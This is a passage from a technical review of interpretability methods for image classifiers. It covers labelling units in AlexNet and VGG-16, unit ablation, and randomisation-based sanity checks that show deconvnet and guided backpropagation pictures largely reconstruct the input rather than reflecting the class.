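| 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The calculated widths exceed those given earlier for Zeiler and Fergus's network, mainly because the original AlexNet moves its first filters four pixels at a time. In layer five, the measured field covers only about 14% of the calculated area. A projection can spread over the whole calculated area, so faint marks far from the centre may have little to do with the unit's response. But a patch of 11 pixels is small and may miss a larger region in which no single part is essential.

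Zhou and colleagues then cropped the photographs to the regions that activated each unit and showed the top 60 for each unit to paid workers. The workers named the common theme, marked images that did not fit it, and classed the theme as one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each set included three images that did not belong, to check that the workers were attentive. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. Zhou and colleagues analysed only the units with precision above 75%, which made up about 60% of each layer.

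In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units (55%) were counted as object detectors and 115 were not. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different kinds of lamps, although the network was trained without object labels. The network trained on objects had fewer units that responded to objects and scenes, and more that responded to colours, simple elements and parts of objects. Its units tended to match its training labels, and fifteen of them responded to dogs.

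Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, had raters check whether the workers' names for the scene network were valid. The counts by layer are as follows:

| Layer | Units | Units with a valid name | Named after objects | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 22 | 9% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 109 | 28% |
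| 4 | 384 | 258 | 127 | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 114 | 45% |

The rise with depth is clear, but fewer than half of the units in the last layer passed this check as object units. Another 23 responded to textures, 21 to scenes and 16 to parts of objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* allows that textures or parts may also contribute to the labels.

The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in the SUN photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene category. This suggests that training produced more units for objects that help to tell scenes apart, but a correlation across objects doesn't show that the network uses any particular unit.

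### Labelling units automatically

Paying people to name every unit is slow for larger networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the task using photographs in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. Their method finds where a feature map's activation is in its top 0.5% across all the photographs, enlarges this pattern to the size of the photographs, and compares it with the marked area of each concept. It scores each comparison by intersection over union, the measure used in the segmentation tests, and names the map after the highest-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

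This threshold is lenient. If the map's pattern and the marked concept had the same total area, a score of 0.04 would mean that only about 8% of the pattern lay on the concept. The threshold is low partly because a pattern limited to the top 0.5% of positions cannot cover much of a common object such as a wall. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks.

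For units with a valid human name, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in layer five and 37% in layer one, compared with 91% and 82% of the human names. A unit's name can be uncertain even when its pattern is clear. For one unit in layer four, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk".

Bau and colleagues also asked whether single units are the right thing to name. They replaced the 256 outputs of layer five with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts matched by a unit fell by 80%. The mixing hardly affected accuracy, however. Zhou and colleagues report in the journal version that, after the upper layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.9% with the original outputs and 51.7% with the mixed ones. Starting a projection from a single unit in AlexNet is reasonable because its units match nameable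 concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do, but a network's accuracy does not guarantee such matches. Batch normalisation, which many later networks use, significantly lowered the number of matches while slightly raising accuracy.

### How selective an "object detector" is

Naming a unit from its top 60 images doesn't show how it responds to other images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly.

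One unit in layer six is a poor detector of Monarch butterflies, even though 59 of its 60 strongest activations came from photographs of them. Those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found the activation threshold that best separates Monarchs from other photographs, counting errors as a share of each group. Even then, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something else. No unit they examined in the last three hidden layers responded to every member of one class more strongly than to all other images. The closest was a unit that responded more strongly to 8% of the Monarch photographs than to any photograph of something else.

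The 99% figure is not as bad as it looks, because only 0.17% of the photographs are of Monarchs. A detector that responded to every Monarch and to just 5% of the other photographs would still be wrong in about 97% of its detections.

Gale and colleagues then examined units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in networks trained on scenes. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses.

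| Network trained on Places365 | Units labelled "bus" | Buses among each unit's 100 strongest activations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7 | 8% to 53% |
| GoogLeNet | 17 | 0% to 41% |

None of these units reached the 75% that Zhou and colleagues had required in 2014, but the best one had an average activation of 157.6 for photographs of buses, compared with 15.2 for other photographs. By chance, buses would account for 0.3% of its strongest activations. The test may also somewhat underrate these units, because the networks had learned from scenes, and a photograph that ImageNet labels "traffic light" counts as an error even if it contains a bus.

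One unit helps to show where the disagreement lies, because it can look like a good detector by one measure and a very poor one by another. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes this unit, which is in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a dataset with no "airplane" label. With a simple threshold, its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else. If the two accuracies were equal, about 99% of the photographs above the threshold would still not be of airplanes, because there are so many more photographs in the other classes.

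Gale and colleagues' results show that we can't infer that an object is present just because the unit named after it is active. The researchers suggest that their butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. A "bed" unit might likewise respond to large, pale, horizontal surfaces. Its name would nearly always fit in photographs of bedrooms, but a viewer could guess "bed" in those photographs without consulting the unit.

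### Disabling units

Disabling a unit shows whether the network's answers depend on it, whatever the unit responds to. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) disabled units one at a time in networks trained on Places and ImageNet. They were responding to earlier research that found that units selective for one class were not especially important to overall accuracy, and warned against drawing conclusions from such units.

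One unit in layer five of a scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Disabling it reduced overall accuracy across 365 categories only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. Another unit responded to waterfalls, and disabling it reduced accuracy on that category by 50 points. Such losses have little effect on overall accuracy because each category makes up less than 0.3% of the test.

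For more than half of the units in layer five, disabling the unit lowers accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Some of these losses could be due to chance, since the largest of 365 changes will be sizeable even if the unit has no special role. The largest gains provide a rough check, because chance would produce gains as well as losses, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as slight. They also disabled several units together, choosing at each step the unit whose loss lowered accuracy on a category most. Accuracy on that category fell by about 28% on average after five units and by more than 40% after ten, while disabling random units made a negligible difference.

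In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training photographs, then measured the effect of removing the top units on other photographs. Using the same photographs for both steps would have exaggerated the effect. For each category, they tested how well their VGG-16 could distinguish it from all the others, a task on which guessing would be 50% accurate. Of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the four most important for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

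| Units disabled | "Ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units brought the network's accuracy on ski resorts close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered it by less than four points. The pattern held across all 365 categories. Accuracy averaged 53.0% without each category's 20 most important units, and fell by an average of 3.6 points with only those 20. This is strong evidence that the network's classifications depend on small groups of units, whether or not "snow" or "tree" is the right name for any of them.

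The names given to units matter when they are used to explain a classification, as in the claim that the network recognises a ski resort by its snow. The minimal images support a similar claim about bedrooms, because the bed was usually among the objects that could not be removed without causing a misclassification. Together with the loss of accuracy after disabling a bed unit, this is fairly good evidence that scene-trained AlexNets use beds to recognise bedrooms. However, the two findings come from different trained networks, and both describe averages over many photographs. Explaining the classification of a single photograph would require running both tests on that photograph.

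Explanations limited to units with clear names may also be incomplete. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept were important to many categories, while units important to only one category or none were harder to interpret. The units that distinguish a bedroom from a hotel room could be among those without clear names.

Bau and colleagues also examined how activations inside the network change when an attack causes a wrong label. They altered the pixels of a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a viewer to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. They rose in units for beds, sofas and people's heads, at places in the photograph where there were no such things. The active units help to explain the classification, but their names do not always describe what is in the photograph.

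## Tests that change the unit, the class or the weights

If projecting a class score back to pixels produces a picture that explains the score, the pictures for "bedroom" and "kitchen" should differ even with the same photograph and network, because the two scores depend on the photograph through different weights. Pictures for different hidden units should differ for the same reason. A picture of what a network has learned should also change when random numbers replace the learned weights.

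These tests need no outline of the correct object and no partly covered photographs, so they avoid the main difficulties of the tests described so far. However, they can only rule out an explanation. A picture that stays the same when the class changes cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another, but a picture that changes may still be wrong. The seven-pixel example showed that the deconvnet can produce the same picture for two outputs, and several groups have measured how similar the pictures for different outputs are in trained networks.

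### One photograph and several starting points

A deconvnet picture depends on the starting values, which select a unit, and on the forward record, which comes from the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus's display changes both at once, because each unit has its own nine photographs. If the backward pass only kept some outlines from those photographs, the pictures would therefore differ between units even if the starting unit made no difference. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the forward record as an indirect specification of the unit, because it comes from a photograph that excites that unit strongly.

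To separate the two influences, they ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the forward record fixed and changed only the starting values. They started from the most active unit, a random unit that still gave a non-blank picture, and a random non-negative mixture of all the units. They did this at the last pooling layer and at the class scores, using the deconvnet, the gradient map and their hybrid, which resembles guided backpropagation.

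The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layer. The mixture is the most informative case because it corresponds to no unit or class, yet it gave much the same picture as the most active unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the record from the forward pass largely determines the result, and that reversed networks give "poor direct characterizations of neurons", especially deep ones. Methods that build an image from random noise to excite a unit avoid this problem because they start without a chosen photograph, and their switches and ReLU masks change at every step.

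The pictures were compared by eye, and at the pooling layer the choice of random unit made similar pictures a little too easy to find. In the gradient map and the hybrid, an inactive unit blocks the signal at its own ReLU, which leaves the picture blank. The random unit must therefore have been one that the house also activated, and two active units with the same receptive field may well respond to some of the same things. This objection does not apply to class scores, which have no ReLU, and their pictures differed least.

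Zeiler and Fergus's own pictures may have been more specific to the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi found their own deconvnet pictures less sharp than the published ones and suspected the custom network of 2013 was the reason, but they could not obtain a copy to check. The grass example also suggests some dependence on the unit, since a picture determined by the photograph alone should have included the objects in front of the grass. Projecting a second layer-five unit from the same nine photographs would have tested this, but Zeiler and Fergus showed only the one map.

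### Two classes for the same photograph

Nie and colleagues changed the class on a larger scale. They first used a photograph of a tabby cat and started the backward pass through VGG-16 from the highest class score and from several random ones. The gradient map changed greatly, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. Then, for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and measured the Euclidean distance between the two resulting pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for the other two methods. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

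A large distance can arise without any information about classes, so it doesn't establish Nie and colleagues' interpretation that the gradient map highlights pixels that matter to a particular class. Two pictures scaled to length 1 have a distance of 0 if they are identical and about 1.41 if they have nothing in common, which is nearly true of two images of random noise. The gradient map's average distance was also much larger in a VGG-16 with random weights, where no output stands for any class.

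The result for the gradient map seems to conflict with that of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that this map also barely changed. But the two studies used different networks and compared different things. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at the pictures, in which the gradient map is a fuzzy patch over the main object. The other study calculated a distance pixel by pixel, which also registers changes in fine detail. Both findings could be right if the patch stays in place while the values inside it change.

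In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method. This method shifts every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. VGG-16 then labelled the photograph "busby", a tall fur hat that some soldiers wear. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures barely changed.

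This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to explain a mistake. A researcher who wants to know why the network answered "busby" gets a clean picture of a panda, nearly the same as the one that accompanied the correct answer. In Bau and colleagues' altered ski-resort photograph, the change of label showed in the units' activations, but no comparable change was visible between the two panda pictures.

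The panda is only one photograph, and the change in its gradient map needs a control. Altering the photograph at random by the same amount, without changing the label, would show whether the map changed because of the new label or would have changed after any small disturbance.

### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the photograph and the class fixed and changed the weights. Their main procedure, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

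1. Compute the picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the picture again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new picture with the original.

They applied this to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to small networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. They tested the gradient map, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two together. They did not test the deconvnet.

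The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues counted them as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once, a change that a picture of the magnitudes alone would not show.

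Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. Because the labels are then unrelated to the images, such a network can only memorise its training set, and it does no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation gave a somewhat different picture from the one for a network trained on the correct labels, but the picture still looked plausible, with positive values on most of the digit.

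The claim that guided backpropagation shows no change at all is too strong, because part of the published result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug had kept the pictures for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were random.

Nie and colleagues tested which weights affect the visualisation by loading VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and leaving the later layers random. As they loaded more trained convolutional layers, the visualisation showed less of the background. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, whether the fully connected layers above were trained or random made almost no difference.

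They also did the reverse, randomising one layer of the fully trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture. Randomising a layer in the third group left the picture sharp but with much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth group left it sharp and free of background. Guided backpropagation therefore depends mainly on the learned weights in the earlier convolutional layers, and very little on those in the upper layers, which combine the features into class scores.

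### Similarity scores for the deconvnet

Sixt and colleagues tested the deconvnet, guided backpropagation, several variants of LRP, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, RectGrad and DeepLIFT. All of these methods replace the ordinary gradient with a modified backward rule. The tests used 200 validation images and were run on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

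To compare two pictures A and B, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), as Adebayo and colleagues had done. For each small patch, it is

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)/(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁) × (2σₐᵦ + C₂)/(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)

where μₐ and μᵦ are the mean values in the patch, σₐ² and σᵦ² the variances, and σₐᵦ the covariance, which is large when the two pictures are bright and dark in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the denominators away from zero. Identical pictures score 1.

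They first compared the picture for the correct class with the picture for a random class. The scores fell into two groups:

- Very close to 1 for the methods that failed, which included the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.
- Between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Randomising the weights from the top down split the methods into the same two groups. The failing methods' similarity scores stayed close to 1 even when the randomisation had reached convolutional layers, and the methods split the same way on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass. It explains the difference between the scores for a photograph and a reference image, and it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass.

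Even the methods that passed gave fairly similar pictures for two different classes. This fits the suggestion that a gradient map can keep its general shape while its details change. But an SSIM very close to 1 means that almost nothing in the picture depends on the class.

Sixt and colleagues also ran what was in effect a numerical version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's random mixture. Instead of selecting a class, they sent random starting values backwards through the network, using five starts per image and 1,000 in all. They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of the resulting signals, which is 1 if the two differ only in strength. All the methods they analysed except DeepLIFT and the simplest form of LRP reached at least 0.99. With these methods, after enough layers, the starting values affected little more than the brightness or the sign of the picture.

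The studies agree about the deconvnet, although only three of the four tested it:

| What changed | Networks | Pictures that hardly changed | Pictures that clearly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting unit (2016) | AlexNet | deconvnet, hybrid, gradient map | none |
| Class or altered photograph (2018) | VGG-16 | deconvnet, guided backpropagation | gradient map |
| Weights (2018) | Inception v3, small networks | guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | gradient map, Grad-CAM |
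| Class or weights (2020) | VGG-16, ResNet-50, small network | deconvnet, guided backpropagation, most other modified rules | DeepLIFT |

Sixt and colleagues suggest some reasons why few researchers had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers can easily blame the network for a strange picture. The usual test images also contain only one kind of object, so viewers rarely had reason to ask for an explanation of a second class. Scene photographs would be a harder test, because one room may contain evidence for both "bedroom" and "living room". None of these studies used a network trained on scenes, but VGG-16 and AlexNet have the same layers whichever labels they learn, so a different outcome seems unlikely.

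### Replies to the randomisation tests

The most detailed reply is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022). Several of them had devised LRP, which also does poorly in these tests. They began with a different test, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 regions that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient map and integrated gradients, although they do worse in the tests that randomise the weights. The comparison did not include the deconvnet.

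One of their explanations concerns noise. If a method produces random noise, its pictures before and after randomisation have no covariance, and SSIM is then at most

C₂/(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)

For pictures scaled from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If each picture has a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, so a useless method would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain why the gradient map scores so well.

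They also argue that a correct explanation should keep some of its shape after randomisation. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers remain trained for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a good explanation leaves the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two groups of units are equally large, and every activation in one is at least five times every activation in the other. The formula that Binder and colleagues derive gives a probability of at most about 6% that random weights will make the weaker group contribute more to the next unit.

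In residual networks, an explanation may also stay similar after weights are randomised because a block's shortcut carries the signal past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. The explanation barely changed, as it should when the scores change so little.

These are good arguments against ranking methods by how much their pictures change, but they defend the deconvnet much less well. A random last layer gives every class new weights, and no shortcut connection bypasses that layer. Changing the class involves no random weights, so the test uses the same network whose answer needs explaining. Shared lower layers are a reason to expect similar pictures for two classes, but not nearly identical ones when the network scores the classes very differently. The argument about noise explains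 why a poor method can pass, but not why a clear picture would stay the same.

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, but they object to using it to choose between two methods that both pass.

The contradiction they started from may have a simple explanation. If a photograph has one main object and the test concerns that object's class, a visualisation that marks the main object whatever the class will do well, because the regions it ranks highest are the right ones for that class. This may also be why the deconvnet came second in the region-removal test of Samek and colleagues, which covered only the top-ranked label. To tell whether a visualisation marks evidence for a particular class or only the main object, a researcher would need photographs with evidence for two classes, and would have to check whether removing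 the regions marked for one class lowers that class's score more than the other's.

The pointing game of Zhang and colleagues came close to this kind of test on its more difficult photographs. Subtracting a second map improved their deconvnet variant's results on those photographs, so the backward signal must retain some trace of the class. Sixt and colleagues regard such subtraction as a partial remedy. The Excitation Backprop version applies the correction at the last layer, and they expect the class information to fade again in networks with more fully connected layers.

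### Changing the task instead of the weights

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the data. If every image contains one object on a plain background, the method may produce a picture of that object for both a trained and a random network, so the similarity is weak evidence about the method.

Yona and Greenfeld built images with more than one object, then trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. A third network of the same design had random weights. With both the gradient map and guided backpropagation, the trained networks' pictures highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the random network's. Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason on these grounds to prefer one method over the other.

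This result partly supports guided backpropagation, because it shows that the picture can reflect what a whole network has learned to pick out. But the two networks were trained separately, so their convolutional layers had different filters, and the experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that guided backpropagation depends on those filters. The method could therefore pass this test and still give the same picture for every class within one network. A network with both a shape output and a digit output would allow a comparison in which the filters stay the same.

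More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to the maps of a new image classifier, HiT, and measured the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. It inferred from the low similarity that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The test doesn't establish this, because random noise would also produce a low similarity.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) changes the test to compare backward passes, treating each as a probability distribution over routes through the network. It measures the Hellinger distance between two such distributions, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they share no route. For gradients and a form of LRP, this distance rose when the first layer was randomised and stayed near its value for a fully random network. The LRP maps, however, still correlated with the originals after all the weights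 had become random. The rank correlation was 0.454 for a map in a vision transformer and 0.341 for a different LRP map in VGG-16.

A calculation can therefore depend heavily on the weights even when the image it produces does not. This may help researchers who use the routes themselves, but a person looking at a heatmap has only the image. The paper acknowledges this, stating that "the map-level failure stands". Its tests did not include the deconvnet.

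### Class scores and early layers

The evidence against deconvolution is strongest for pictures that start from a class score. For a given photograph, the deconvnet produces nearly the same picture for "tabby cat" as for a randomly chosen class. It would presumably do the same for "bedroom" and "hotel room". Starting from the difference between the two scores is unlikely to help, because the first rectification turns that difference into a non-negative mixture of units. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that such mixtures produce much the same picture as a single unit. Explaining why a network chose one room over the other requires another method, such as disabling units and recording both scores.

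Top-down randomisation cannot test a projection from an early layer such as layer two. The projection doesn't use the weights above that layer, so the picture should stay exactly the same when they are randomised. Tests of early layers should instead check whether the picture changes with the unit and with the weights at or below it.

In layer one, the projection certainly depends on the unit, because it is the unit's own filter. Springenberg and colleagues obtained clear patterns from the lowest three layers of their network without using a photograph, so those patterns could only have come from the unit and the weights. These tests therefore largely leave intact Zeiler and Fergus's descriptions of corners, edges and colours in layer two.

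Layer five lies between the two cases, and its pictures of dogs and keyboards did most to make the method attractive. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment suggests that much of what viewers recognise in them comes from the choice of photographs, though the grass example suggests that the unit still has some influence. Researchers can show how much by printing each projection beside that of another active unit at the same position in the same photograph.

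## Why the projections resemble the input image

The deconvnet produces nearly the same picture for every class, and that picture clearly resembles the photograph. Nie and colleagues explain both facts by arguing that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation largely reconstruct the photograph, and can do so without learned features. They start with a network with random weights, because a recognisable picture from such a network can only come from the architecture and the backward procedure.

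### Averaging the filters that respond to a patch

The network has a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. (Nie and colleagues count the input as a layer and call it a three-layer network.) Let yⱼ be the j-th patch of the photograph x, wᵢ the i-th of N filters, each with p weights, and Vᵢⱼₖ the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. The score for class k is

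fₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · max(wᵢ·yⱼ, 0)

All the weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Guided backpropagation keeps a weight V only if it is positive and the filter responded to the patch. It then adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by V, at the position of that patch. Patch j of the picture therefore receives

Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼₖ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·yⱼ > 0]

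With many filters, this sum is close to N times its average term. Because V and w are independent, that average is the product of two averages. One is the average of max(V, 0), which is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, for every class k.

To find the average filter, we can split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Let u = y/‖y‖ be the patch scaled to length 1, so that w = z·u + r, where z is a Gaussian number with standard deviation c and r is at right angles to u. The filter responds exactly when z is positive. This condition has no bearing on r, which points in all sideways directions equally often and averages to zero. The part along the patch averages

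∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) dz = c/√(2π)

The filters that respond to a patch therefore average out to a copy of the patch, with length c/√(2π) if the filters that did not respond count as zero. Multiplying the two averages by N gives the contribution to the picture:

N · (c²/2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

This expression does not depend on the class. The "bedroom" and "kitchen" scores have different positive weights, so guided backpropagation selects different filters for each, but both selections are large random samples with nearly the same average.

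### From patches to the whole photograph

The patch's own length has dropped out of the result. If one patch is (3, 4) and another is (0.3, 0.4), both come back as multiples of (0.6, 0.8), although the second was ten times fainter. Once the overlapping patches are added up, pixel m of the picture is proportional to

xₘ · Σ 1/‖yⱼ‖, summed over the patches j that contain the pixel

The result is the original photograph with each pixel multiplied by a factor that is larger in faint surroundings.

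Theorem 1 makes a stronger claim, that the picture is approximately x itself. For this, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length, and they ignore pixels near the border, which fewer patches cover. Their appendix introduces the first assumption with the word "ideally", and few photographs satisfy it. A photograph of a bedroom with a dark corner and a bright window does not, for example. However, neither assumption involves the class, so the argument that the class drops out does not need them. An unevenly brightened photograph would also still be easy to recognise.

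According to the paper's acknowledgements, Leon Sixt, lead author of *When Explanations Lie*, pointed out an error in the proof of Theorem 1. The acknowledgements do not describe the error. In the current version, the theorem's result is still "≈ x" for a sufficiently large number of filters.

### Why the other two rules give noise

The same averages show what happens under the other two ReLU rules:

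| Method | Average weight from the class score | Average filter | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 | along the patch | 0 |
| Deconvnet, no pooling | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | along the patch | along the patch |

The gradient map uses only the filters that responded to the patch, but multiplies them by weights of both signs, which cancel on average. The deconvnet has only positive weights, but includes even the filters that did not respond, so the filters themselves cancel. Both pictures therefore look like Gaussian noise (Theorem 2).

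The deconvnet's noise does not depend on the photograph, because this network has no switches, whereas the gradient map depends on both the photograph and the class. The gradient map correctly gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. It looks like noise because a random network's score depends on the pixels in a disorderly way.

### Switches as a substitute for the mask

When max pooling follows the ReLU, the deconvnet returns each value to the position of the largest response in its pooling region. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if any position in the region was active, the switch points to an active one. The switches therefore act roughly like the forward ReLU mask in guided backpropagation: they select filters that responded to the patch, and their average again points along the patch. Samek and colleagues had already suggested that the image-specific part of a deconvnet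 picture comes from max pooling, and this selection of filters explains how.

Nie and colleagues identify two situations in which the substitution fails. An active position gets nothing if another position in its region had a larger response. If no position in the region was active, the switch still selects one, and the deconvnet adds a filter that did not respond, as happened with the tie in the seven-pixel example. Guided backpropagation can come as close as desired to its average if the layer has enough filters, but adding filters does not remove the deconvnet's errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

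The second failure should be most common in smooth parts of a photograph. A random filter responds positively to a given patch half the time. If the four responses in a 2 by 2 region were independent, all four would be inactive only one time in sixteen. But on a plain wall the four patches are almost identical, so a filter that is inactive at one position is usually inactive at all four. Nearly half the regions are then empty, and the filters these regions add almost cancel the ones that responded. A deconvnet with random weights should therefore recover edges better than plain surfaces.

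### Experiments with random networks

Nie and colleagues tested these predictions on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat, using random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their convolutional network had 256 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, that moved two pixels at a time. They compared it with a fully connected network in which each of 4,096 hidden units received the whole photograph.

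| Random network | Guided backpropagation | Deconvnet | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | recognisable | noise | noise |
| The same with max pooling | recognisable | recognisable | noise |
| Fully connected | noise | noise | noise |
| VGG-16 | recognisable | recognisable | noise |

The second row confirms the theory most clearly, since adding one pooling layer changed the deconvnet's output from noise to a picture of the cat. The fourth row matters more for interpreting published projections, because both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail from an untrained VGG-16. A recognisable dog or keyboard in a projection is therefore no evidence that the network has learned to recognise them.

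The fully connected network fails because it has too few filters for their size. Nie and colleagues cite a bound under which the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. For filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, they estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. As N grows, the recovered patch grows in proportion to N, while the random remainder grows only in proportion to √N. For a single patch, the ratio of the first to the second is about √(N/p)/π. If m patches overlap at each pixel, the ratio increases by a further factor of √m, because their random parts partly cancel.

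For the convolutional network, N is 256, p is 147 and about 12 patches cover each pixel, which gives a ratio of roughly 1.5. In the fully connected network, p is 150,528 and no patches overlap, so the noise is about 19 times as strong as the image. Small filters make the recovery possible, which is why Nie and colleagues name local connections, along with the backward ReLU, as a main cause of the clear pictures.

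They also varied the numbers of filters and hidden units. Guided backpropagation gave better pictures as either number rose, but even 70,000 hidden units did not give as good a picture as a convolutional network with 64 filters. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they had shrunk the photograph for the fully connected network to 64 by 64 pixels to save computation. By the calculation above, the two networks should have had about the same ratio of image to noise, near 0.75, but a viewer can pick out a cat more easily when the noisy picture has twelve times as many pixels.

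Nie and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks by arguing that the backward signal reaching the first layer again consists of approximately independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so it can replace V in the argument above. Their proof neglects the effect of any single unit on whether a unit above it is active, which is reasonable in a wide layer with random weights. The VGG-16 experiment and their visualisations of photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff support the result.

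In ResNet-50, the pictures were similar but had a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues suspect that the shortcut connections cause it. Another possible cause is filters that move more than one pixel at a time, which ResNet-50 uses to shrink its feature maps. Oramas and colleagues traced a similar grid to such filters.

### Eight ways of reversing a network

Random networks show what the backward pass can recover without learning. Mahendran and Vedaldi had earlier looked for the parts of the procedure that matter in a trained network. They combined two ways of reversing max pooling with four ways of reversing the ReLU:

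| Reversed ReLU | Unpooling with switches | Unpooling to the centre of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mask and rectification | hybrid, similar to guided backpropagation | hybrid without switches |
| Rectification only | deconvnet | no forward record |
| Forward mask only | gradient map | gradient map without switches |
| Neither | switches only | no forward record |

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran all eight versions on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. The image edges appeared only in versions that rectified the backward signal. Adding the forward mask made the picture much sharper, but switches improved it only slightly. The hybrid without switches was arguably sharper than the deconvnet, which has them. They concluded that sharpness depends mainly on rectification, then on the masks, and least on the switches.

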